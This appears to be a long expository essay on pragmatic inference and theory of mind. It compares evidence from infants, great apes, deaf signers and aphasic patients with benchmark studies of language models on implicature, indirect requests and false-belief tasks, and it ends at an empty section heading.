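Common ground enters through the starting probabilities. If the two had just been talking about the man in the hat, the listener might start with a probability of 3/4 that the speaker meant him. Hearing "glasses" would then give

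(1/4 × 1) / (1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3) = 1/2.

The reasoning can go a level deeper. A speaker who anticipates the pragmatic listener will say "glasses" only 1/5 of the time for the face with the hat. On hearing "glasses", a listener who models that speaker gives the hatless face a probability of 5/6. The extra level changes the probability much less than the first did.

Everyday implicatures work in a similar way. In a test item from *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026), someone asks Betsy how their friend Alex did at a talent show, and she replies only that Alex sang a song. She could easily have praised the performance, so the listener concludes that it was dull. Unlike in the example of the faces, the listener has to think of what else Betsy might have said, because nobody supplies a list.

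Hu and colleagues cite rational speech act models that capture how people understand metaphor, irony and indirect speech. The models' success does not prove that listeners carry out the calculation. Suppose a listener in the two-face game just counted what speakers meant by each word. If both faces came up equally often, "glasses" would refer to the hatless one three-quarters of the time, so the listener would reach the same answer from experience, without thinking about anyone's mind. A language model could do something similar with text, so a correct answer is weak evidence of how the model reached it.

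### Whether infants can meet Grice's conditions

Grice himself worried that his analysis required "too sophisticated a state to be found in a language-destitute creature". The philosopher Richard Moore, in *Gricean Communication and Cognitive Development*, sets out three versions of the worry:

- A communicator who wants to change someone's beliefs seems to need the concept of a belief, including the idea that beliefs can be false.
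- The audience seems to need complex inferences to get from behaviour to intentions.
- Both seem to need deeply nested thoughts. The listener must grasp that the speaker *intends* her to *recognise* that he *intends* her to *believe* something, which makes four layers.

This would be a problem for the theory that children learn language by working out what speakers intend to communicate. If children acquire some of the abilities they need for this through language, they cannot need all of those abilities to start learning it.

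One reply is that infants have these abilities. Some non-verbal tests suggest that they understand false beliefs, and Sperber and Wilson propose a specialised human mechanism for understanding communication. Moore argues instead that simple communication needs much less. A person who points at something may intend another person to believe a fact about it, but may also intend only that the other person see it, attend to it or look towards it. These simpler intentions also fit Grice's structure, and they don't require the concept of a belief. People need only treat others as having goals and as having seen some things but not others. Chimpanzees can do this. For example, a subordinate prefers food that a dominant animal has not seen.

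To answer the worry about inference, Moore cites Mitchell Green and Dorit Bar-On, who hold that gaze, posture and emotional expression can reveal a state of mind directly. On this view, an observer can see that someone is frightened without having to infer it from their face. Moore also argues that an act can have the structure Grice described even if the communicator cannot entertain four nested layers of thought.

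Experiments with infants fit the less demanding accounts at least as well as the more demanding ones. Tomasello describes a study by Behne and colleagues (2005) in which 14-month-olds found a hidden object when an adult pointed to its location for them. In a control condition, the adult held her hand in a similar shape while looking at her watch, with no sign that she was communicating. Tomasello takes the comparison as evidence that infants can tell when a gesture is for them. But they could do this by noticing eye contact, without representing intentions about intentions. Shwe and Markman (1997) offer stronger evidence from older children. In their study, 30-month-olds corrected an adult who misunderstood their request, even when the misunderstanding got them the object they had asked for. They evidently wanted to be understood as well as to get the object, though by that age they had been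 learning language for well over a year.

The less Gricean communication demands, the weaker the case that it was the late, hard step, because apes may be capable of it too. Moore cites orangutans and bonobos that pointed to show an experimenter where a tool was hidden. The experimenter needed the tool to feed them, so Tomasello could reply that they were making a request rather than offering information to help the experimenter. If both are right, the rare change was the wish to use open communication for someone else's sake, not open communication itself.

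### Implicature and irony in language models

Early tests showed that fluent language models could be poor at implicature. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) tested models on exchanges in which an indirect answer implies yes or no. For example, answering "Did you leave fingerprints?" with "I wore gloves" implies no. People averaged 86% on 600 such exchanges, where guessing would give 50%. Models trained only to predict text scored about 60% at best unless the prompt contained worked examples. GPT-4, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions, scored 82%, and 86.5% when it reasoned step by step.

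With five examples in the prompt, a model from the company Cohere scored 65% before instruction training and 75% after it. The network stayed the same size, so the extra training seems to have helped. This suggests that predicting text had not by itself made the model reliable at using what people imply, at least at the scale of models in those years.

Hu and colleagues compared seven language models with 374 people on several kinds of non-literal language. In an item about an indirect request, a woman points at a full bag of garbage as her husband is about to leave and asks, "Are you going out?" The larger models came close to human accuracy on some tasks but did worst on irony, humour and deliberately broken maxims. When they were wrong, they usually chose the literal meaning, as people do. They also kept much of their accuracy on most tasks when Hu and colleagues scrambled the words of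 the background story, so they may have been relying partly on associations between words rather than on understanding the situation.

Explaining Grice's theory in the prompt can help small models, though not on every task. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) compares results with and without such an explanation. In three small models, the explanation raised accuracy on irony by 15 to 23 percentage points, but accuracy on polite deceptions fell by 2 to 11 points.

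More recent models make a different kind of mistake, often reading too much into a scene. In *DRInQ*, Arai and Ren (2026) kept a question fixed and varied the situation. "Have you done your homework?" is a rebuke when a stern father asks a daughter who is playing games, but an admission when a panicked student asks her classmates. On 400 difficult items, people averaged 88%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 67%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 65% and GPT-5 62%. In one item, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one who is struggling with groceries whether to carry some of them. People took this as an offer of help, but a model took it to mean that the younger child clearly could not cope.

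This gap exaggerates how often models and people differ in ordinary conversation. Arai and Ren chose many of the items because people had disagreed with a model's interpretation. GPT-4o scored 82% on their full set of validated items. They also kept only items on which at least four out of five people agreed, which guaranteed a high human score. The models they tested are from 2025 or earlier, so the results do not measure the strongest models of late 2026.

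### Acting on indirect requests

Choosing the right interpretation from a list is easier than acting on a hint. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) rewrote requests to email assistants in different styles while keeping the task the same. An indirect version hinted at the request, stated a need or made an observation. The table shows results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, with changes in percentage points.

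| Wording | Answering questions about emails | ToolTalk (conversations with tool use) | WorkBench (office tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.8% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Direct | +0.3 | −2.0 | −2.6 |
| Indirect | −3.2 | −22.4 | −10.7 |
| Formal | −1.0 | −13.9 | −12.2 |

The three tests measure success differently, so drops can't be compared across columns. In the two tests that required actions, the agents mainly left out required actions and rarely took wrong ones, as we would expect if they sometimes treated a hint as a remark. But formal wording, which leaves the request explicit, lowered scores more than half as much as indirect wording did on ToolTalk, and slightly more than indirect wording did on WorkBench. Some of the loss must therefore come from sensitivity to style rather than a failure to infer what the user wants.

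An agent might also register what a user wants and still not act on it. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, looked for this in six small and medium-sized open models. The models read messages from people who were sharing something they had made and wanted either appreciation or criticism. Kwon trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to use the model's internal activity just before it replied to identify which of the two the sender wanted. Even when the sender only implied the wish, for instance by mentioning that the object was a birthday present for his mother or that it was going in his portfolio, the probe was right 87% to 95% of the time, compared with 65% for a classifier that used only the words.

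The replies were less reliable. When senders made clear that they were proud of their work and wanted it appreciated, three of the six models still offered unwanted feedback in 35% to 43% of cases. The other three respected the wish in 82% to 93% of cases. Kwon then altered the internal activity of the first three models along a direction related to the sender's intent, and they respected the wish in 85% to 98% of cases. The information was already present in these models, but they did not make full use of it in their usual replies.

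## Theory of mind in apes and children, and what language adds

People use theory of mind to work out what a speaker means. Decades of experiments suggest that apes have some of this ability too, since they seem to keep track of what others want and have seen. This makes it hard to argue that theory of mind is unique to humans and is therefore the rare change behind language. Researchers still disagree about whether apes understand that others can be mistaken, and about how much of the human ability comes from language.

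### The false-belief task

In *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind" and tested whether a chimpanzee has one. They showed an adult chimpanzee, Sarah, videotapes of a person struggling with a problem, such as bananas out of reach, a locked cage or a broken heater. They gave her several photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as a stick, a key or a lit wick. Sarah consistently chose the right photograph, which suggested she understood what the person was trying to do.

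She might also have chosen the key simply because she associated keys with locks. Daniel Dennett and other philosophers who commented on the paper suggested a better test, in which someone acts on a false belief. When people's beliefs are true, an observer can predict their behaviour from the facts alone. For example, someone who wants chocolate will go to the cupboard that contains it. Observers who consider the person's beliefs will make a different prediction from those who don't only if the person is wrong about which cupboard that is.

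A false-belief task tests whether someone predicts that another will act on a belief that the test-taker knows to be false. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the first well-known version in 1983. They told children a story and acted it out:

1. Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out to play.
2. While he is away, his mother uses some of it for a cake and puts the rest in a green cupboard.
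3. Maxi comes back and wants his chocolate.
4. The experimenter asks the child where Maxi will look for it.

The right answer is the blue cupboard. None of the three-year-olds answered correctly in both stories they heard, compared with 57% of the children between four and six and 86% of those between six and nine. Those who failed usually pointed to where the chocolate really was. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes a simpler version with two dolls, Sally and Anne, in which Anne moves a marble from Sally's basket to her own box. Most children start to succeed on tasks like this soon after their fourth birthday.

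### Food competition between chimpanzees

Researchers can't ask a chimpanzee where Maxi will look, so they watch what apes do. *Theory of mind in animals* (Krupenye and Call, 2020) reports that apes wait more patiently for a person who tries but fails to give them food than for one who refuses. Apes also move in front of a person before gesturing.

Subordinate chimpanzees prefer food that a dominant has not seen. They may understand what the dominant knows, or they may just avoid any food that a dominant has looked at, which is called the evil-eye hypothesis. Kaminski and colleagues (2008) tested this hypothesis with a game that *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes. Two chimpanzees, a subject and a competitor, took turns choosing from three buckets. Both had seen an experimenter hide food in one bucket, only the subject had seen food go into another, and the third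 was empty. When the competitor chose first, out of the subject's sight, the subject avoided the bucket that both knew about, which the competitor had probably already emptied. When the subject chose first, either piece of food was a reasonable choice. A chimpanzee that simply avoided food a rival had seen would have avoided it in both cases.

Chimpanzees failed several experiments that tested whether they understood false beliefs. A competitor or partner saw food hidden and was then absent while someone moved it. The chimpanzees saw both events but did not exploit the other's mistaken belief about where the food was. Call and Tomasello (2008) concluded that chimpanzees understand others in terms of goals and perceptions, but not beliefs.

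Sceptics think even this goes too far. A chimpanzee may have learned that others go for food in front of their eyes, and could use this rule without understanding that they see the food. Krupenye and Call answer that each experiment would need its own rule, so a single ability to track what others see and know is the simpler explanation. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because an animal that has lived in a group for years may well have learned many rules.

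Ravens and jays are also sensitive to what others can see. The ancestors of birds and apes separated over 300 million years ago, so this ability probably evolved at least twice. If so, its evolution was not astronomically improbable, by the same argument from repeated origins that Shulman and Bostrom apply to animal intelligence. Any late hard step in theory of mind would have to come after this ability.

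### Whether apes understand false beliefs

The older tests required apes to remember a series of events, hold back from grabbing food and make a choice. In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016) made the task less demanding by showing chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans short films and using an eye-tracker to record where they looked.

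In one film, an unfamiliar apelike character called King Kong steals a stone from a man and hides it in one of two boxes while the man watches. Kong then moves the stone to the other box and later takes it away. In one version the man is absent for both the move and the removal, and in another he misses only the removal. When he returns, he reaches between the two boxes, which doesn't show which one he will open. An ape that expects him to act on his false belief should look at the box where the man last saw the stone. The other film has the same structure, except that Kong himself hides in one of two haystacks.

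The apes looked first at the expected place in 20 of 30 cases with the haystacks and in 17 of 22 cases with the boxes. Chance would produce the haystack result about one time in ten, but the overall preference among the 29 apes that saw both films was statistically significant. Because the object was gone, the apes could not succeed by looking at its real location. But Krupenye and colleagues acknowledge that the apes could still have relied on a rule that people search for things where they last saw them.

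Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019) addressed that objection in a follow-up, *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*. They first gave 47 apes first-hand experience of a new barrier. For some it was opaque, and for others it was a mesh that they could see through up close, although the two looked identical from a distance. All the apes then watched the same film, in which the man hid behind the barrier while Kong moved and removed the object. Because the man's behaviour was the same for both groups, the apes could judge whether he had seen what happened only from their own experience of the barrier.

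The apes that had experienced the barrier as opaque looked longer at the box where the man had last seen the object, while the others showed no preference. We would expect this if apes used their own experience to work out what the man could see. However, this difference did not appear in their first looks, the measure the earlier result depended on.

| Film | Apes tested | Apes that looked at either place | First looked where the man falsely believed the object was |
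|---|---|---|---|
| Haystacks (Krupenye and colleagues) | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Boxes (Krupenye and colleagues) | 30 | 22 | 17 |
| Boxes, opaque barrier (Kano and colleagues) | 23 | 13 | 7 |

The better-controlled experiment depends on the looking times of 13 apes in its most important condition, and most of the apes in the study had already taken part in the earlier experiment.

Tomasello, a co-author of the 2016 study, told the Duke Chronicle (2016) that apes succeeded when they only had to look, but that there was no evidence that they used this knowledge in strategic action. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (Buttelmann, Buttelmann et al., 2017), which he also co-authored, describes behavior closer to such action. A person tried to open a box that had contained an object, which someone had moved to another box. If he had not seen the move, he presumably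 wanted the object, and the helpful response was to open the other box. If he had seen it, he presumably wanted the empty box for some other reason. As a group, the apes distinguished between these situations, but they could have done so by treating the person as uninformed, without attributing a false belief to him.

### Bonobos that point for an ignorant partner

If apes recognise that someone lacks information, they might supply it. Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, tested three male bonobos, including Kanzi, who was famous for having learned to communicate with symbols. Each bonobo sat opposite a human partner while a second person hid food under one of three cups. A barrier stood between the partner and the cups. In some trials it had a window that let him see where the food went. After the second person removed the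 barrier, the partner waited ten seconds, wondering aloud where the food was, before he responded. The bonobo received the food if the partner found it.

Each bonobo had 24 trials of each kind. The odds that a bonobo would point were about 3.4 times as high when the partner had not seen the food hidden, and the bonobos pointed sooner. One bonobo pointed less when he was tested with no partner present, so he was not just reaching for the food. Catherine Crockford, a primate researcher who was not involved in the study, told Michigan Public (2025) that at least two of the three animals had shown the effect.

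*Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes* (Tauzin, 2025) offers an explanation based on rewards. Pointing does not improve the bonobo's chance of a reward when the partner already knows where the food is, but it can triple that chance when the partner would otherwise guess among three cups. Townrow and Krupenye found no sign that the bonobos learned this during the test, but the bonobos had already learned in training that they need not point when the partner watched the hiding. When an opaque barrier made a trial look unfamiliar, they may have gone back to an old habit of pointing at things they wanted. Tauzin adds that human infants, but not apes, adjusted their pointing to inform an ignorant partner in his own experiments, which had larger samples and did not train the subjects beforehand.

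Other critics suggested that a bonobo might point because it does not know whether the partner will get the food, without understanding that he is ignorant. In *Reply to Royka and Santos*, Townrow and Krupenye (2025) accept that their experiment cannot rule this out. The experiment does show that bonobos respond to what a partner has had the chance to see, at least when they want food from him. Whether apes ever inform others in order to help them is a separate question about motives.

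### Recursive theory of mind

Recursive theory of mind is reasoning about what another person thinks about someone's thoughts, which may be one's own. Psychologists classify theory of mind by how many layers of thought it involves. In examples from *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind*, David uses first-order theory of mind when he thinks that Jessica knows there is a newspaper on the table, and second-order theory of mind when he thinks that Jack believes that Jessica knows this.

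Perner and Wimmer tested second-order beliefs in 1985 with a story about an ice-cream van. John and Mary see the van in the park, and Mary goes home for money. The driver tells John that he is moving to the church. On the way there, the driver also tells Mary, but John does not know this. John later hears that Mary has gone to buy an ice cream, and the child is asked where John thinks she has gone. The correct answer is the park. Mary's belief is correct, so the child can answer correctly only by thinking about what John believes that Mary believes. Children typically pass this test at around six or seven, two or three years after they pass first-order tasks.

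No experiment has shown that apes can do anything similar. Townrow and Krupenye suggest that apes may track knowledge, ignorance and simple beliefs, while humans may have evolved more recursion and the ability to follow more complex beliefs. They also mention level II perspective-taking, which means understanding how the same thing looks to someone else, as a possible human speciality. This lack of evidence is not conclusive, because second-order tests almost always use a story and nobody has found a good way to run them without language.

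Even in humans, recursive theory of mind is limited. Premack and Woodruff noted that about four embedded steps make people uncomfortable, so the difference from apes could be one of degree. In a study of 89 Turkish children, *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind* found that children who were better at embedded sentences were also better at second-order beliefs, but performance on a demanding test of working memory was the best predictor. This fits Cantlon and Piantadosi's view that greater general capacity was the decisive change. If Moore is right that simple communication can have Grice's nested structure without anyone thinking through all the layers, recursion may also have followed the first human communication rather than made it possible.

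### Failed replications with infants

Children, like apes, do better on tests that require only looking. In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds look longer, as if surprised, when an actor searches where a toy really is instead of where she last saw it. As *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* recounts, the study started a dispute over whether infants represent beliefs or something simpler. Later experiments seemed to find the same sensitivity in younger infants. Hirshkowitz and Rutherford (2021), in *Longer looking to agent with false belief*, found that looking times differed between true and false beliefs at 7 months, but not at 6.

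If infants understand beliefs before they can talk, the understanding cannot come from language, but several of the best-known findings of such early understanding have been hard to repeat. In 2007, Victoria Southgate and colleagues showed 25-month-olds a film in which a person would reach through one of two windows for an object that was no longer there. Of 20 children, 17 looked first at the window that matched her false belief. In *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* (2018), Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues failed to reproduce the result with 48 children and then again with 78.

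In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), including two of the original team, tested 160 children with the original films. Only about half looked to where the person was about to reach, even in trials that did not involve a false belief. The films therefore did not get children to predict the reach, so the test could not show whether they understood beliefs.

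ManyBabies, a consortium of more than 800 researchers in over 50 countries, repeats important infant experiments in many laboratories at once. It made new films for its theory of mind project, which began with a simpler question than false belief. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) asked whether viewers distinguish someone who knows from someone who does not. In the films, a bear pursues a mouse through a tunnel with two exits. Viewers should expect the bear to come out on the mouse's side if it saw where the mouse went, and they have less reason to expect this if it did not.

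The 703 adults behaved as predicted. According to figures in Zimmer (2025), *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, they spent roughly 58% of their looking time on the mouse's side when the bear knew and 38% when it did not. The 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, showed the opposite pattern, spending about 56% when the bear knew and 66% when it did not. Nobody had predicted this, and its meaning is unclear. Toddlers may not distinguish knowledge from ignorance in this way, or they may have looked at the mouse's side for some other reason. In their review of the consortium's first decade, *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) write that testing more infants has often exposed measurement problems without solving them.

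These failures are also relevant to the ape result, because Krupenye and colleagues modelled their films on Southgate's. The thefts and fights in the ape films may have held the apes' attention better than the original films held the toddlers'. But the ape result, which depends on 52 first looks by about 40 animals, may also turn out to be fragile. The evidence that apes track what others have seen is much stronger, because it comes from many experiments of different kinds.

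### Deaf children and a new sign language

Most deaf children have hearing parents who do not know a sign language at their birth, so many of these children learn their first language late. They watch people all day but miss most conversation. In a 2007 study of 176 deaf children between about four and eight years old, Brenda Schick and colleagues found that those with hearing parents were behind on false-belief tasks, whether they used sign language or spoken English. Those with deaf parents, who had signed with them from birth, did as well as hearing children of the same age, so deafness itself did not cause the delay. The late learners were behind even on tasks that required little language, so they had not merely misunderstood the questions.

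A delay might mean only that language speeds up something that would have developed anyway. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) studied this question in Nicaragua, where deaf people had no common sign language until new schools brought deaf children together in the late 1970s. The children began to create a language, and each group of younger pupils made it richer. Pyers and Senghas asked older and younger signers to choose the picture that completed a story about a false belief. The older signers, who were adults by then, had grown up with an early form of the language. They used few signs for mental states, such as thinking and knowing, and did worse on the task than the adolescents. Over the next two years, some of them began to use more of these signs and also improved on the task.

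The groups were small, and signers who learned new signs for mental states may also have had more conversations of every kind. But the older signers had failed despite more than twenty years of experience with other people. Deanna Gagne and Marie Coppola (2017) studied Nicaraguan adults who had never learned a conventional language and communicated with their families through gestures of their own. These adults also failed false-belief tasks, despite decades of watching people interact.

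Watching people, then, is a poor way to learn what these tasks require, and language supplies much of what is missing. This is encouraging for learning theory of mind from language, but it does not show that language is enough, because everyone in these studies also had a body, a family and wants of their own. Typical human infants may also start with considerable abilities, including whatever apes have.

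People blind from birth cannot see where others are looking or what they have seen, and they rely much more on what people tell them. Marina Bedny and colleagues reported in 2009 that when blind adults heard stories about beliefs, they used the same brain regions as sighted adults. So visual experience of other people, at least, is not essential for theory of mind.

### Training with "she thinks that"

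The linguists Jill and Peter de Villiers have proposed that children gain a format for representing false beliefs by mastering sentential complements, such as the clause "that the marble is in the basket" in "She thinks that the marble is in the basket". The whole sentence can be true even if the marble is somewhere else. Few other constructions work this way. For example, "She left because the marble is in the basket" is true only if the marble is there.

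Two training studies from 2003 tested the idea on children who did not yet understand false beliefs. In one, Courtney Hale and Helen Tager-Flusberg divided 60 preschoolers into three groups. The first practised sentences about what a character had said when his words did not match what he had done. The second practised false-belief tasks, and the third practised relative clauses, such as "the boy who has red hair". The first group improved at both the sentences they had practised and false-belief tasks, although their training was about what people said, not what they thought. The relative-clause group did not improve at false-belief tasks.

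Heidemarie Lohmann and Tomasello trained 138 three-year-olds. Some handled objects that looked like one thing but were really another, while an adult said almost nothing about them. These children made no progress. Others discussed the same objects with the adult, first as what they seemed to be and then as what they were, without using words like "think". They improved, and so did children who heard sentences with "think that" and "know that" about ordinary objects. Children who had both kinds of training improved most.

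So grammar helps, but conversation about different points of view can help without it. German gives another reason to doubt that grammar alone is decisive. It uses the same construction for wanting as for thinking, as if English speakers said "She wants that he goes to bed". Perner and colleagues found in 2003 that German-speaking children understand such sentences about wanting well before they understand false beliefs.

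These experiments test learning from language most directly, because the researchers chose what each child heard. A few sessions of talk improved three-year-olds' understanding of false beliefs more than direct experience of misleading objects did. But all of these children could already talk, and they may have been close to understanding false beliefs when the training began.

Zimmer's thesis reports an experiment in which 27-month-olds already distinguished "know" from "think" and preferred the speaker who sounded certain. Children therefore hear such words for a year or more before they typically pass a false-belief task.

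### Mind-reading as a taught skill

Cecilia Heyes and Chris Frith went further in a 2014 paper that compared reading minds with reading print. Writing is only a few thousand years old, too recent for natural selection to have equipped the brain for it. Yet experienced readers all use similar brain regions, because teaching has reshaped regions that evolved for other purposes. Heyes and Frith proposed that children likewise learn explicit understanding of mental states from adults, who talk to them about what people think, want and know. They accepted that humans may inherit a simpler, automatic way of predicting behaviour.

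The age at which children start to pass false-belief tasks varies between cultures, as this account would predict. David Liu and colleagues (2008) compared Chinese and North American children and found differences of two years or more between communities. Claire Hughes and colleagues (2005) studied 1,116 pairs of five-year-old British twins and found that differences in theory of mind came mostly from their environment and much less from their genes.

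The twin study doesn't rule out a strong genetic basis for theory of mind. A trait can have such a basis in the species even if genes explain few of the differences between individuals. Nearly all humans are born with two legs because of their genes, but most people with one leg lost the other to an accident or illness. Krupenye and Call point out that any form of theory of mind found in apes can develop without human language or culture. Language could therefore at most have enriched it, for instance by giving people concepts of mental states or letting them embed one thought in another. Kanzi is a poor example for this argument because he was trained with symbols, but that objection hardly applies to the experiments with chimpanzees.

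It is also unclear how the tradition started, since the first teachers had nobody to learn from. Heyes and Frith could reply that reading raises the same question, and that people developed it gradually over many generations. If they are right, the full human theory of mind was partly a product of language and could not have been the rare change that made language possible. The simpler abilities that humans share with apes might then have been enough for a first, limited language, and language and mind-reading could have improved together from there.

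Their account also gives the most support to the idea that theory of mind can be learned from language alone. Adults teach children about minds mostly in words, and much of what they teach also appears in novels, letters and gossip.

### Aphasia and separate brain networks

Once people have a theory of mind, they can apparently use it without grammar. Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal (2000) studied a man with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, who could not understand or produce sentences. He still passed false-belief tasks that used props and very simple prompts. Ian Apperly and colleagues (2006) tested another man with severely impaired grammar, using films that he could follow without language. He passed both first-order tasks and second-order ones, which involve reasoning about what one person thinks another person thinks. He evidently did not need to form a sentence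 like "He thinks that she thinks" to reason this way.

Both men had used language normally for decades before they fell ill. People might need language to acquire an ability but not to keep using it, so the men's cases are compatible with those of the late-signing deaf children.

Brain imaging supports the same conclusion. People understand sentences using a network of regions mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, and they think about other people's thoughts using a different network, which includes the temporo-parietal junction, behind and above each ear. Cory Shain and colleagues (2023) used data from 151 people to test whether the language network also does some of this social reasoning. The language network responded more to written stories about false beliefs than to control stories, but most of that difference came from the wording of the stories, and the effect disappeared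 when people watched a film without words.

The two networks still work closely together. Alexander Paunov and colleagues (2019) found that their activity rises and falls together more than one would expect of unrelated systems, especially when people listen to language. Early experience of language also seems to shape the social network. Hilary Richardson and colleagues (2020) scanned deaf children, 12 of whom had first encountered sign language late, some at age seven. In those 12, the right temporo-parietal junction responded less selectively to stories about mental states, as it does in younger hearing children.

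Separate networks in the adult brain show that processing sentences and reasoning about minds are different skills in humans, and that damage to one can spare the other. They do not rule out learning theory of mind from language. A learner that has only language might acquire both skills, but its fluency would not be evidence that it had learned to reason about minds.

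## Theory of mind in language models

A language model learns to predict the next word in text written by people, who often write about what others think, want and fail to notice. Suppose a training text tells the story of Maxi and his chocolate and continues "Maxi opened the". A model that tracks only where the chocolate is will predict "green", the cupboard his mother moved it to, but the next word is "blue", the cupboard where Maxi left it. Training then adjusts the network to make "blue" more likely, which strengthens anything in it that keeps Maxi's view separate from the facts. Novels, court reports and quarrels on internet forums all contain cases like this, so a model could learn to track beliefs without anyone setting out to teach it.

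A model could also predict the blue cupboard just by learning that characters in stories usually look for things where they left them. On ordinary stories, this shortcut gives the same answers as tracking beliefs. To tell the two apart, researchers need unusual stories, tasks in which the model has to act, or evidence from inside the network.

### Early results and small alterations

Sean Trott and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-3 to estimate how much of theory of mind people could learn from exposure to language alone. They gave the model and a group of people short passages about characters with true or false beliefs. GPT-3 did better than chance but worse than the people, although it had processed more language than anyone encounters in a lifetime. Trott and colleagues concluded that exposure to language could explain part of the human ability, but not all. *Belief-reality separation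 lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) cites a larger study by Trott's group from 2026, which tested 41 open models. Larger models were more sensitive to what characters knew, but the statistics of language still did not fully account for human answers.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes the dispute that followed as models improved. For a study published in 2024, Michal Kosinski used 40 false-belief tasks written by an assistant who did not know his hypothesis. The tasks were new, so models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. In 2023, Tomer Ullman had shown that small changes to such tasks could make a model fail. In one standard task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", cannot see inside and believes the label. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could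 see the popcorn and no longer had a false belief. GPT-3.5 passed many of the original tasks but failed altered ones like this.

Three-year-olds make the opposite mistake of overlooking false beliefs that a character does have. GPT-3.5 may have recognised the type of story and given the usual answer. James Strachan and colleagues (2024) later found that GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tasks and beat them on irony and non-literal remarks. However, high scores on standard tests do not resolve Ullman's objection.

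### The same problem in two settings

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, argue that tests designed for children cannot establish whether language models have a theory of mind. They define a theory of mind as a causal model of how beliefs, desires and costs produce behaviour. It should make sensible predictions, apply equally well to situations that differ only on the surface, and work both from mental states to actions and from actions back to mental states. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o in November 2024.

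In their first setting, a character stands beside a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. The character cannot see the contents but has beliefs about them, and he likes apples, oranges or both. The language model has to predict which container he will open. Nine possible sets of beliefs and three possible desires make 27 combinations. Walking to the basket makes sense in only four of them, when he thinks the box contains only a fruit he dislikes and the basket contains one he likes. Always answering "box" would therefore be right 85% of the time. GPT-4o's answers fitted a full model of beliefs, desires and the effort of walking better than they fitted this rule.

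The second setting is a film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each lasts two hours, so the character can see only one. Genres replace fruits, and waiting replaces walking. Every case in one setting has a counterpart in the other, so a model that applies the same theory to both should give matching answers. The correlation between GPT-4o's action predictions in the two settings was only .48. The correlation was .78 for inferring what the character believed from what he did and wanted, but .18 for inferring what he wanted.

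Differences between the settings may explain some of this mismatch. Someone who dislikes oranges can take an apple from a mixed box, but someone who dislikes romance has to sit through the romantic parts of an action-romance film, and might reasonably wait for a pure action film. The low figure for desires is also hard to interpret, because opening the nearest box reveals little about a person's tastes. The answer therefore depends largely on prior assumptions, which can reasonably differ between fruit and films. Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o with rule-based models of human reasoning, so the study does not show how closely people's own answers would match across the two settings.

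Their last test avoids these problems because it compares answers within one setting. GPT-4o inferred from an action what the character believed or wanted, and the researchers then checked whether it would predict the same action when given that mental state. A model that consistently uses one theory of mind should pass almost every time, even if that theory is strange. GPT-4o passed less often than that in both settings. This is better evidence that it lacked a unified causal model, although it comes from only one model, which does not reason at length before answering.

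### Reasoning models and new alterations

Since then, developers have used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested several of them on new stories based on Ullman's alterations, because newer models might have seen the published stories in training. Models could earn partial credit for reasoning that was close to correct. The table averages their scores over the two stories for each kind of alteration.

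| Model | Five kinds of alteration | The two hardest kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90% | 0% |
| Grok-3-mini | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 25% |
| Claude, without reasoning | 70% | 0% |

The cleanest comparison is between the two versions of Claude, because the researchers could turn its reasoning on and off. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and writes "nike shoes" on it. With reasoning off, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes, but when the researchers asked why, it corrected itself and pointed out that Jake had just put the toys there. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps models find a correct answer they could already reach, and does not give them a new way to think about minds.

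In one of the hardest stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Adu will notice that the flower has moved as soon as he returns, because it was on top of the chest and not inside. In its reasoning, Claude called the story "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues think models that reason still sometimes miss what a character can see because the difference from the classic task is obvious only to someone who pictures the scene. Claude may also have recognised the story too quickly, as Ullman complained that earlier models did.

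The same models all passed first-order tests like the Sally-Anne test, and only Grok-3-mini made a mistake on second-order ones. In longer stories with up to five levels of mental states, Claude with reasoning answered every question correctly. Recursion therefore seems less of an obstacle for these models than a small change in who can see what. But false-belief stories are famous, and some models' reasoning identified the story as a known test.

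### Reporting beliefs and acting on them

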